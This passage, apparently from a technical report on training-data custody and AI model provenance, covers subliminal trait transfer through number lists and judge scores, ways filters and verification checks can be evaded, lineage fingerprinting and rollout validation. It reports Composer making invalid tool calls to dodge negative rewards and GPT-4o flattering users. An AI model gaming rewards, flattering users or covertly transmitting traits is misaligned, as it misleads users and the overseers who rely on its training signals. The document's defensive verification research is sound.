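These tests measured values, mostly through one-word answers. Factual knowledge probably carries over from the underlying language model too, since a reward model needs some of it to judge answers. A reward model built on an unfiltered language model could therefore score a correct virology protocol above a faulty one, even if no rater had compared two such protocols. The custody regime would need a transcript of the reward model's training that starts from its random initial weights. Building the reward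 model from the same filtered base as the student would make this easier, because one transcript could cover most of both models' training.

### Principles, rubrics and judges

With AI feedback, a *judge model* replaces the rater. The developer gives it a written principle, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", or a rubric that lists the criteria for earning marks. The judge receives these instructions with the student's answers and returns a choice or a score. The developer can use the choices to train a reward model or use the scores directly as rewards.

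The Prover can hash the principles and rubrics, and the Verifier can read them, but reading them doesn't always reveal what knowledge the training rewards. A rubric that gives a mark for naming a particular enzyme contains the fact it rewards, so a filter could flag it. If the rubric instead gives a mark "if the protocol would work", it contains no biology, and the judge has to rely on the biology in its own weights. That knowledge then determines which attempts the training reinforces.

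If the judge belongs to another company, the Prover may not have access to the judge's weights or training data. The Verifier can still replay the student's updates from saved scores. But it can't recompute the scores after the company retires the judge, and it can't learn where the judge's knowledge came from.

How much knowledge a judge can pass to the student depends on what the judge returns. If training uses only the order of eight attempts, the ranking carries at most $\log_2(8!) \approx 15.3$ bits, or about two bits per attempt. A written critique can carry far more. For example, if the judge explains that a protocol fails because its second step is too hot, and the student rewrites its answer, the revised answer contains that fact. Training on the revised answer can put the fact into the student's weights even if the critique is masked.

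*Distillation*, which is training on a *teacher* model's answers, can carry the most information of these channels. The table uses Schulman's rough estimate of one bit per token of text.

| What the other model supplies | How it affects the student | Rough amount of information | What a content filter can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | It strengthens or weakens the student's own text | At most about 2 bits per attempt when eight are ranked | Only the student's text |
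| A written critique | The student revises its answer and trains on the revision | 200 bits for 200 tokens | The critique and the revision |
| A full answer | The student trains to reproduce it | 1,000 bits for 1,000 tokens | The answer |
| A probability for each token the student wrote | The student shifts towards the teacher's probabilities | Potentially several bits per token | Only the student's text |

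The Prover can hash and filter a teacher's saved answers, just as it can with saved rollouts. Filtering would work well for the biology rule if the answers contained no information beyond what a reader can see in them.

### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model's outputs can pass on a trait to another model even when they don't mention it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The researchers gave a teacher model a preference, for example through a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then trained a student model on the remaining replies and asked it about its favourite animal. The student often acquired the teacher's preference if both came from the same base model, but the effect largely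 did not occur between different base models.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher in weight space, whatever the data are about. This statement of the theorem follows the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

A simplified version with squared error shows why. Let the student start at weights $\theta_0$ and let the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. For a given input, $J$ is the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

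$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's change $\delta$, and it points partly towards $\delta$ whenever the student's and teacher's outputs differ. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because otherwise $\delta$ is not a small change to the student's weights. It also guarantees only the direction of the student's change, and a small step in that direction may have no visible effect on behaviour.

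Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the visible effect depends heavily on the training method. They generated 10,000 valid number lists per dataset and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, and in 50.4% afterward.

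That result came from training only a LoRA add-on. The effect weakened when the add-on was too small or too large and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student's system prompt, which read "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." When the team removed this prompt for the test, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel.

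More data can make a teacher model's traits easier to identify from its student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 animal preferences in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. The teacher's animal gained more than every other candidate in two of the 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. At small scales, students often picked up a related preference instead, such as lions when the teacher preferred tigers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports transfer between similar traits.

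Dong and colleagues also used a system prompt to make a teacher malicious. After students were trained on 40,000 of its number lists, human judges rated 38.0% of their answers unsafe, compared with 3.3% for a control. In another test, number lists from a teacher with extra maths training raised students' maths scores. The students may have learned to use ability they already had, so this doesn't establish that numbers can transmit new facts about a virus, and no experiment described here tested whether they can.

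Using a teacher from a different model family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and trained a Gemma student on 100,000 of its filtered outputs. The student then ranked GPT first among its possible identities. The researchers used LoRA in every experiment, so they didn't test the objection that the effect might disappear in full training.

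### Hidden preferences in a judge's scores

A student can also pick up a hidden preference without training on any text from the model that has it. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an ordinary Qwen model write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, prompted to love a particular animal, judged the lists. The team ranked them by how much more likely each was under the judge's animal prompt than under a neutral one, then trained the student to favour the highest-ranked list over the lowest. When the animal was a cat, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points relative to a control. Swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9 points.

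Subtracting the neutral judge's scores makes the hidden preference stand out more than it would in an ordinary judge's scores, which also reflect everything else the judge responds to. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used the judge's whole score as the reward in a standard group-relative algorithm. Their students wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the judge scored eight attempts at a time. Transfer was statistically established in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, format and animal pair, and six of those 17 used numbers alone.

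To test the cause, Kim and Choi scored the same attempts with two judges that preferred different animals. When they trained students only on the average of the two scores, the students changed as much overall, but the preference no longer transferred. The part of the scores that differed between judges had carried the preference. That part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so an audit of a judge's average behaviour would probably miss it.

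The effect was small. A typical transfer changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers shifted in only two of the 12 combinations tested that way. The students had at most 1.7 billion weights and trained for 80 steps, so the effect of a long run on a frontier model is unclear. Kim and Choi also used judges prompted to value rudeness or harshness, and some students' choices when describing themselves shifted in that direction by up to one percentage point.

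Transfer was not established for any combination in which the judge came from a different model family than the student. Those judges' scores also contained hidden preferences, but they favoured different attempts, which did not push the student towards the same animal. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about hidden traits when the judge is related to the student. An unrelated judge can still pass on knowledge openly, by rewarding correct virology answers.

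### What screening by content can catch

A content filter checks text for prohibited material, which number lists don't contain. A stricter filter could ban the symbols that seem to carry the teacher's trait, but in *A balloon effect* (2026), Kim and Choi found that the trace often moves elsewhere. They prompted one teacher to love snails and asked it for numbers. When they banned digits, it sometimes wrote "snail". When they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it produced words starting with "sn".

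Subtler traces behaved similarly. In 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, a teacher banned from using its overused symbol began to overuse another. The broadest ban still cut the trait's transfer to a student to about a quarter of its original strength. Kim and Choi also halved the transfer by altering the small circuit in the teacher that produces the trait in its output, but this requires access to the teacher's weights.

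Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained models on uniformly random numbers, estimated which numbers pushed a model towards naming a chosen animal, and excluded some of the others from the training targets. This changed the animal that the models named as their favourite. Inspecting the numbers could not have revealed a trait, because they were random and the signal lay in the choice of which ones to train on.

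A Prover could use the same trick to push the weights in a chosen direction with harmless-looking data, which is another reason to record the loss mask. Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers varied between models and even between training runs with different seeds. The trick would therefore be much harder for a Prover that had to commit to its data and mask before knowing the seed.

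A Verifier with access to weights has another option. Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait by fine-tuning the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Skills should vary between the resulting weight changes $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_m$, because the tasks differ, while a hidden trait should appear in all of them to a similar degree. The method estimates the trait's direction as

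$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary in each direction. Dividing by the variation plays down the skills and leaves what is consistent. When the team greatly amplified this direction, the model began to mention the hidden animal in reply to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait without anyone having to guess it first.

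Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also needs varied datasets from the same teacher, which a regulator would have to require. For the biology rule, the more dependable safeguard is to ask for the training transcripts of the teacher and of any teachers and judges that helped train it.

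### Learning from users

Users also supply feedback, usually without thinking of it as training data. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

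OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with OpenAI's written rules for its models. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

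The weight given to user feedback can matter more than any single rating. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has a weight of 10%, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. The order flips once the weight passes one third, and at 50% the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.65. Someone with a log of every thumbs-up could not explain the change without also knowing the weights.

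Even with its own records, OpenAI could say only that each change "may have played a part". Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. An outside Verifier would probably find it even harder to trace a behaviour to one source of feedback.

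Cursor updates its models from user responses much more often. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

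$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%. The training requires responses to the current model, so Cursor has to release each checkpoint to users before it can collect the data for the next step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its larger coding model. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

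A custody record for this kind of training has to include the rules for turning behaviour into rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. This stopped when Cursor began to count those calls as failures. A log of only the examples used for training would have left out the attempts that explained the problem.

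The Verifier can replay an update from saved conversations and rewards, but it can't regenerate the users' messages and feedback or easily tell whether the users were ordinary customers. A dishonest Prover could have its own staff pose as users, paste in virology articles and approve the answers it wanted. Genuine users could also paste in these articles without the Prover's knowledge, so the corpus filter would have to check conversations before each update.

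### Records that users can ask to delete

Many people don't want a company to keep their conversations or private code. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. But a custody regime requires the same data to stay intact.

Even rare deletions would prevent the Verifier from reproducing most updates exactly. If users delete one conversation in a thousand and each update uses 4,096 conversations, about 98% of updates would lose at least one. The Verifier could loosen its tolerance to allow for the gaps, but a Prover could then hide prohibited training within that tolerance and claim that a user had deleted the data.

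The developer could reduce the conflict by removing names and other personal details before training. If it removed them afterwards, the tokens in the log would no longer match those that produced the update. Many conversations would still be identifiable from their content, especially those that included a company's code.

A more promising approach would be to audit quickly and then delete. The Prover could commit to a hash of each batch as it trained, and the Verifier could rerun a random sample of updates within, say, 30 days. Both could then erase the text and keep the hashes with a signed result. Each hash should include a random value that the Prover also erases, so that nobody can identify a short message by hashing guesses. The Verifier would still see some private conversations during the audit, and nobody could rerun the updates if a suspicion arose a year later.

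A law could instead require developers to keep the data, since the EU's right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations. That would create large stores of private conversations, which would attract thieves. But deleting a conversation does not undo the update it produced. The update's effect stays in the weights and carries over to later checkpoints after the text that could explain it is gone.

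## What does a model inherit from someone else's checkpoint?

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on data that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning. Moonshot's training had set the values of Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights before Cursor made its first update.

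A log that starts with fine-tuning can be perfect and still miss everything the model learned earlier. Suppose the first developer's corpus contained the virology article, and the second developer filters its own data, saves every rollout and commits to each batch. When a Verifier reruns the second developer's updates, the results match because the rerun starts from the same checkpoint, which already contains whatever the model learned from the article.

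The second developer may not know that the article was there. Cursor's team chose their base by testing candidates on predicting the company's own code, coding knowledge and tracking a program's state, and by considering how efficiently each would run. These criteria are sensible for a coding product, but they don't show what data went into the base.

### One long run reported as several

A dishonest developer can create the same gap on purpose by reporting one long run as several shorter ones, a fraud that Shavit describes. Suppose a rule applies to any run that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer needs 3 × 10^25. It can report four runs of 0.75 × 10^25 operations, none of which triggers the rule. This also hides the data used in earlier runs if the Verifier asks only about the last one.

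Shavit's remedy requires every run to start from random weights that a public generator can reproduce from a short seed. If the seed could be as long as the weights themselves, the Prover could encode a trained checkpoint in it. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2^64 starting points, while a model with a billion weights has 2^1,000,000,000 possible settings even if each weight can take only two values. The chance that a given trained checkpoint is among the generator's outputs is therefore negligible.

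Choi and colleagues cite attacks in which starting weights close to the Prover's target still pass statistical tests for randomness, so the Verifier has to regenerate the weights from the seed.

The rule would ban Composer 2 and Occamy-1.0, because both started from another developer's checkpoint. A more practical version would apply to the whole chain of developers. A starting file $\theta_0$ would be acceptable if either

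- $\theta_0 = G(s)$, where $G$ is the public generator and $s$ is a short seed, or
- $\theta_0$ is the final checkpoint of another transcript that the Verifier has already accepted.

Applying the second condition repeatedly leads back through every earlier developer to a random initialization. This version is inferred from Shavit's rule but preserves its purpose. It allows a third-party base only if the base comes with its own transcript.

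The Verifier can check each handover by comparing hashes, since the file that ends one transcript must also start the next. Even a harmless conversion, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, changes the hash, so the transcript has to list conversions as separate steps.

A Prover might also attach an honest developer's early checkpoints to the later part of an unrelated run. When Choi and colleagues spliced two GPT-2 runs this way, the weights jumped at the switch, and later checkpoints showed no lasting memorization of the documents from before it. A Verifier who has the honest developer's data can look for both signs.

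Few existing base models could meet this standard. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, released the exact data order for its Pythia models, so a Verifier could rerun parts of their training today. This would test faithfulness but not uniqueness, because any commitment made now would come after the final weights.

### A lineage with one missing link

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, train the same model in turn. Alder trains it from a public seed, with 7 billion weights, on 10 trillion tokens and keeps a full transcript. Birch downloads the model, trains it further on medical text, publishes the new weights and then closes down, deleting its data. Cedar trains Birch's weights on another 50 billion tokens and also keeps a full transcript. Neither Alder nor Cedar used any document in the prohibited class.

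| Claim about Cedar's model | Can Cedar support it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alder used no prohibited documents | Yes | Alder's transcript, back to the seed |
| Cedar used no prohibited documents | Yes | Cedar's transcript, starting from the hash of Birch's file |
| Birch started from Alder's model | Very probably | A statistical comparison of the two sets of weights |
| At least 98% of the training tokens have a record | Only with proof of how much computing Birch had | Alder's and Cedar's transcripts, plus records of Birch's chips |
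| No prohibited document ever shaped the model | No | None |

The 98% comes from a rough calculation. Suppose a cloud company's records show that Birch rented eight Nvidia H100 chips for ten days and had no others. Shavit puts an H100's peak speed at about 10^15 operations per second, so Birch could have performed at most 6.9 × 10^21 operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 4.2 × 10^10 per token for this model, so Birch trained on no more than about 165 billion tokens. Alder's and Cedar's transcripts cover 10.05 trillion tokens out of at most 10.215 trillion, or about 98.4%.

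That would satisfy a rule about 90% of the training data, but not the biology rule. At peak speed, a single H100 could do the computation for the 300-million-token retraining attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models in about three and a half hours. No realistic limit on Birch's computing would rule this out.

Good test results wouldn't close the gap either, so the more reliable fix is for Cedar to train again from Alder's final checkpoint, without Birch's contribution. Cedar could reuse its documents, but it would have to regenerate any on-policy rollouts, because the old ones came from a different model.

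How much of the training goes unrecorded depends on which transcript is missing. If Alder's were missing and Birch's had survived, about 98% of the training would have no record.

### More than one parent

Some models have several parents. Developers can *merge* two models of the same shape by averaging their weights:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

A merge uses no training data, and a Verifier who has both parent files can repeat the arithmetic quickly. But the merged model needs two transcripts, one for each parent. If each parent is itself a merge of two models, it needs four, and a gap in any of them leaves compliance with the biology rule unproven. A small $\alpha$ doesn't solve this, because nobody has shown that a 5% share of a model carries no usable knowledge.

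Reward models, judges and teachers shape a student without giving it any weights, and each may have started from yet another developer's base. Composer 2 contains an example within a single model. To make it run faster, Cursor added layers that predict several tokens ahead, starting them from scratch and training them to reproduce the main model's output probabilities. These layers could pass the seed rule on their own, even though the main model that taught them was a descendant of Kimi K2.5.

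A lineage record therefore needs to distinguish copying another model's weights from training on its outputs or scores. Training on outputs or scores is easier to hide. In a letter to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite disclosures by American AI companies about three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The three allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges with American models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Moonshot used any of that text to train Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's full ancestry includes at least one American model, whose developer would also have to supply a transcript.

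### How common are borrowed bases?

When Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, its announcement mentioned "a base model" without naming it. According to the committees' letter, within hours an independent developer examined the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers and found an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Anysphere then confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base model, and one of its founders called the omission "a miss".

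Cursor apparently had permission to use the model. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulates Cursor and describes an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Cursor has since been open about the base model, and Rush names it in the first paragraph of *A technical report on Composer 2*. Composer 2.5 also builds on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

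The letter asks how Anysphere checks base models for backdoors and tampered weights, and how it will tell customers where each model came from. It does not ask what Moonshot trained on, which Anysphere may not know.

The investigation ended with a report on 20 November 2026 by the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin.

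IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so tracing payments would have revealed very little about this use.

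The report can't show what share of American companies do this. Its case studies cover three companies, and some of its evidence comes from classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). According to the April letter, Chinese models grew from 1% of AI workloads worldwide in late 2024 to 30% a year later, but the letter's source for this is a Medium blog post. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that Chinese open models now appear to reach more downstream users than American ones, but warns that adoption is inherently hard to measure.

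*SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Switching to an American base model might settle the committees' concerns about foreign influence, but it wouldn't improve custody unless the model's developer also handed over a transcript.

### Finding an undeclared ancestor

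A model's weights may reveal its base model even if the developer doesn't name it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from independent random weights.

The tests rely on the arbitrary numbering of a neural network's *hidden units*, the small components in each layer that respond to patterns in the input. Swapping units 17 and 500 along with their connections doesn't change the model's outputs. If two models start from different random weights, unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally keeps their order.

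One test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, then checks whether paired units have the same number. With four units, unrelated models would produce the pairing 1–1, 2–2, 3–3, 4–4 by chance one time in 24. With thousands of units, a close match is practically impossible by chance.

A more general version shuffles the first model's units $T$ times and measures how similar each shuffled copy is to the second model. Leaving out how it handles ties, the result is

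$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original}}{T + 1}$$

A small $p$ suggests a shared origin. With 99 shuffles it can't fall below 0.01, whereas the pairing test has no such floor.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. For the related pairs they list in detail, the pairing test's $p$ was too small for the computer to represent, below about 10^−308. One of those pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a maths model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares an origin with Llama 2.

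A Prover can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which is easy and leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming connections, and anyone who moves one set apparently has to move the other to keep the outputs the same. The test pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set of connections, and checks whether the pairings agree. If a Prover has shuffled four units, both pairings might be 3, 1, 4, 2, and that agreement reveals the shared origin.

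This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it also identified all 69 related pairs. It still worked under a stronger attack, in which the team replaced one of a model's 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained substitute, repeating the experiment for each block. A Prover who replaced all 32 at once might have more success evading it. An earlier fingerprinting method, based on products of weight matrices, withstands simple shuffling, but Zhu and colleagues found other changes that defeat it.

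The false-alarm rate depends on the Verifier's threshold. For unrelated pairs, the second test's results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about one pair in 20. In one experiment, the team trained two models on the same data from different seeds and compared them at four points. One comparison gave 0.027, which would be a false alarm at that threshold. A Verifier who checked a model against 1,000 possible bases at 0.05 would get about 50 false alarms. A threshold of one in a billion should remove nearly all of them and would still have caught every related pair in the study.

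The second test can also compare individual parts of two models, which helps when a developer has borrowed only part of a model. Meta used some layers of Llama 3.1-8B to build two smaller models, and the test identified which ones.

For a custody regime, these tests have three main gaps:

- **They need a suspect.** The Verifier must have the weights of both models, so a base that its developer never released leaves nothing to compare.
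- **They don't show who came first.** A close match could mean that one model descends from the other, or that both descend from a third.
- **They don't detect distillation.** If a Prover trains a new model from an honest random start on a hidden model's answers, the tests correctly call the two independent.

An outsider who can only send prompts to a model has much less evidence of its ancestry. As a baseline, Zhu and colleagues measured how much models' next-token probabilities differed, but this measure did not reliably separate related from unrelated pairs. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet its probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Fine-tuning on code can change a model's outputs a great deal, while similar training data can lead unrelated models to produce similar outputs.

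This was only one simple comparison, and a better-designed *black-box* test (one that uses only a model's outputs) might do well. It would still have to distinguish similarities inherited from a shared base from those produced by similar training. The developer who identified Composer 2's base found its name in the traffic rather than inferring it from the model's behaviour.

### Signatures and lists of ingredients

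Developers can show where a model came from using methods that software companies already apply to programs. In *model signing*, a publisher hashes the weights and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Cedar could use Birch's signature to prove that it had started from the weights Birch published.

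A signature identifies a file but contains no information about how the file was made. Birch's signature would be just as valid if Birch had trained on the virology article.

A *bill of materials* lists a product's components. For a model, it can name the base model, the datasets, the code and their licences. Standard formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX have fields for this information. If Composer 2 had come with an accurate bill of materials, customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 on the first day. Such a list well suits the aim of one group of recommendations in the House report, titled "Know What Is Running".

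A bill of materials lists only what the developer declares, and a developer can leave out a component or describe a dataset only as "web text". With ordinary software, an inspector can sometimes rebuild the program from the listed source code and compare the result with the published file. To check a model the same way, the inspector would have to repeat the training, which requires a training transcript.

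A bill of materials could at least give the hash of a committed transcript for every parent model, or state that there isn't one. Before spending any money on training, Cedar would see that Birch's entry has no transcript.

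## Can generated experience be recorded and checked afterwards?

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on rollouts from strangers' computers, as Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues describe in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). Anyone with a suitable machine could contribute rollouts, while the company's own cluster calculated the updates. The run started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and used about 285,000 maths and programming problems. A contributor could have saved money by running a smaller model or stopping answers early, so Prime Intellect had to check the rollouts it received. A Verifier in a custody regime would likewise have to check rollouts it hadn't generated.

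### The checks on a contributed rollout

For each training step, a contributor's machine downloads a recent checkpoint, a file of about 62 gigabytes, and compares its hash with the one the training cluster published. It then generates answers, and every 32 tokens it saves a fingerprint of the model's last *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token.

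The fingerprinting method comes from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, because differences between GPUs mostly affect the small ones. It treats each kept number's position and value as a point and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. It then stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at two bytes each, plus a two-byte number needed for decoding, for a total of 258 bytes.

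A validator then runs the finished text through the same checkpoint. Generating text is slow because the model produces one token at a time, but the validator already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel, a step known as *prefill*. It recomputes the hidden states and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size. The rollout fails if there are more than 38 mismatches. Two further thresholds cover smaller differences.

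In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest reruns on other GPUs and with other software produced at most 28 mismatches. The hardest cheat to detect, a hidden instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but the margin was small when a provider used 8-bit numbers. Ong and colleagues expect slightly fine-tuned weights to be much harder to detect.

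The remaining checks are simpler:

- **Termination.** An answer must either reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
- **Sampling.** Validators look at the probabilities that the large model assigned to the chosen tokens. If a smaller model wrote the text, an unusual number of them will be close to zero.
- **Task choice.** A seed determines which problems each contributor gets, so that nobody can pick the easy ones.
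- **Reported values.** Rewards and advantages must lie within set bounds.
- **File format.** The training software must be able to load the file.

If a file fails, the system penalises the contributor and removes it from the pool.

Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%. Validation usually took less than a minute, partly because validators checked random subsets of the files. Jaghouar and colleagues put validation at up to 100 times faster than generation, but this figure is probably too optimistic for planning. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, in practice, prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. At that rate, checking every rollout would take 20–33% as much compute time as generating them.

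### What a passing rollout shows

If a rollout passes, the declared weights very probably produced its text. This conclusion depends on the sampling check, because fingerprints alone prove only what Karvonen and colleagues call "reconstructability". A Prover could run the declared model over the virology article, save the fingerprints and get a perfect match, even if the model hadn't generated the article.

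The sampling check would probably catch that fraud, since the model would have given many of the article's words a low probability. But the Prover could instead have the model write a thousand answers and submit the one closest to the article. Each word would then have an ordinary probability, and the large model really would have written the text.

A TOPLOC check also might not distinguish the current step's weights from those of a few steps earlier. Successive checkpoints in reinforcement learning differ by one small update, and Ong and colleagues expect TOPLOC to have trouble detecting changes of that kind.

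The other parts of a rollout are checked much less thoroughly. The seed shows that a contributor worked on its assigned problem, but not that the problem was suitable. The checks on rewards have a bigger gap. Contributors ran the model's programs on their own machines, and a program earned 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. If a contributor reported 1 for a failing program, the value would still be within the bounds. A validator could rerun the tests, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't list this among their checks.

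INTELLECT-2's tasks didn't involve a search engine or other outside tools. For an agent that uses them, the fingerprints would show that the model had processed a certain page as input, but not that any website had returned it.

Zero-knowledge proofs can't certify that the input was genuine either. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof of inference certifies that a committed model produced an output from a given input. These proofs also require a lot of computation. Ong and colleagues estimate that one earlier system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model and 18 days to check the proof. Newer systems avoid some of this work by proving a whole answer at once.

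### When the trainer is the suspect

Prime Intellect trusted its own training cluster and validators but not the contributors. A custody regime has to guard against dishonesty by the trainer, which has the weights, writes the tasks and usually owns all the machines.

This weakens even the sensible checks. INTELLECT-2 computes the seed for choosing tasks as

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{number of submissions for this step}$$

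An outside contributor has little control over these numbers, but a Prover that ran the whole network could keep registering new addresses until the formula selected the tasks it wanted.

The earlier proposal for the Verifier to supply the random numbers would fix this, and Karvonen and colleagues' experiments show how tightly a shared seed constrains a model's text. To choose a token, common inference software adds random noise to the model's score for each candidate and takes the highest total:

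$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i(\sigma), \qquad \hat{t} = \arg\max_i z_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, $T$ is the temperature, which controls how varied the text is, and $g_i(\sigma)$ is noise computed from the seed $\sigma$. If the Prover reports the token $t^*$, the Verifier measures the gap $z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$.

Suppose $T$ is 1 and two candidate tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9, so the totals are 2.1 and 2.4 and the second token is chosen. If the Prover reports the first token, the gap is 0.3. An ordinary difference between GPUs might reverse a near tie, but many gaps of 0.3 would point to a false rollout.

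In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, even though the hardware was not perfectly reproducible. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates. The method detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens. The smallest faults were harder to find. When a sampler picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time, the standard test failed to detect this fault for a Qwen model running on mixed hardware. A variant of the test that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked better.

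Allowing a few mismatches leaves a Prover some freedom that exact replay would remove. If 2% of the tokens in a 10,000-token rollout have two or three nearly tied candidates, the Prover could choose among them in about 200 places. That is far less freedom than picking the best of a thousand rollouts, and the Verifier might notice if the choices formed a pattern.

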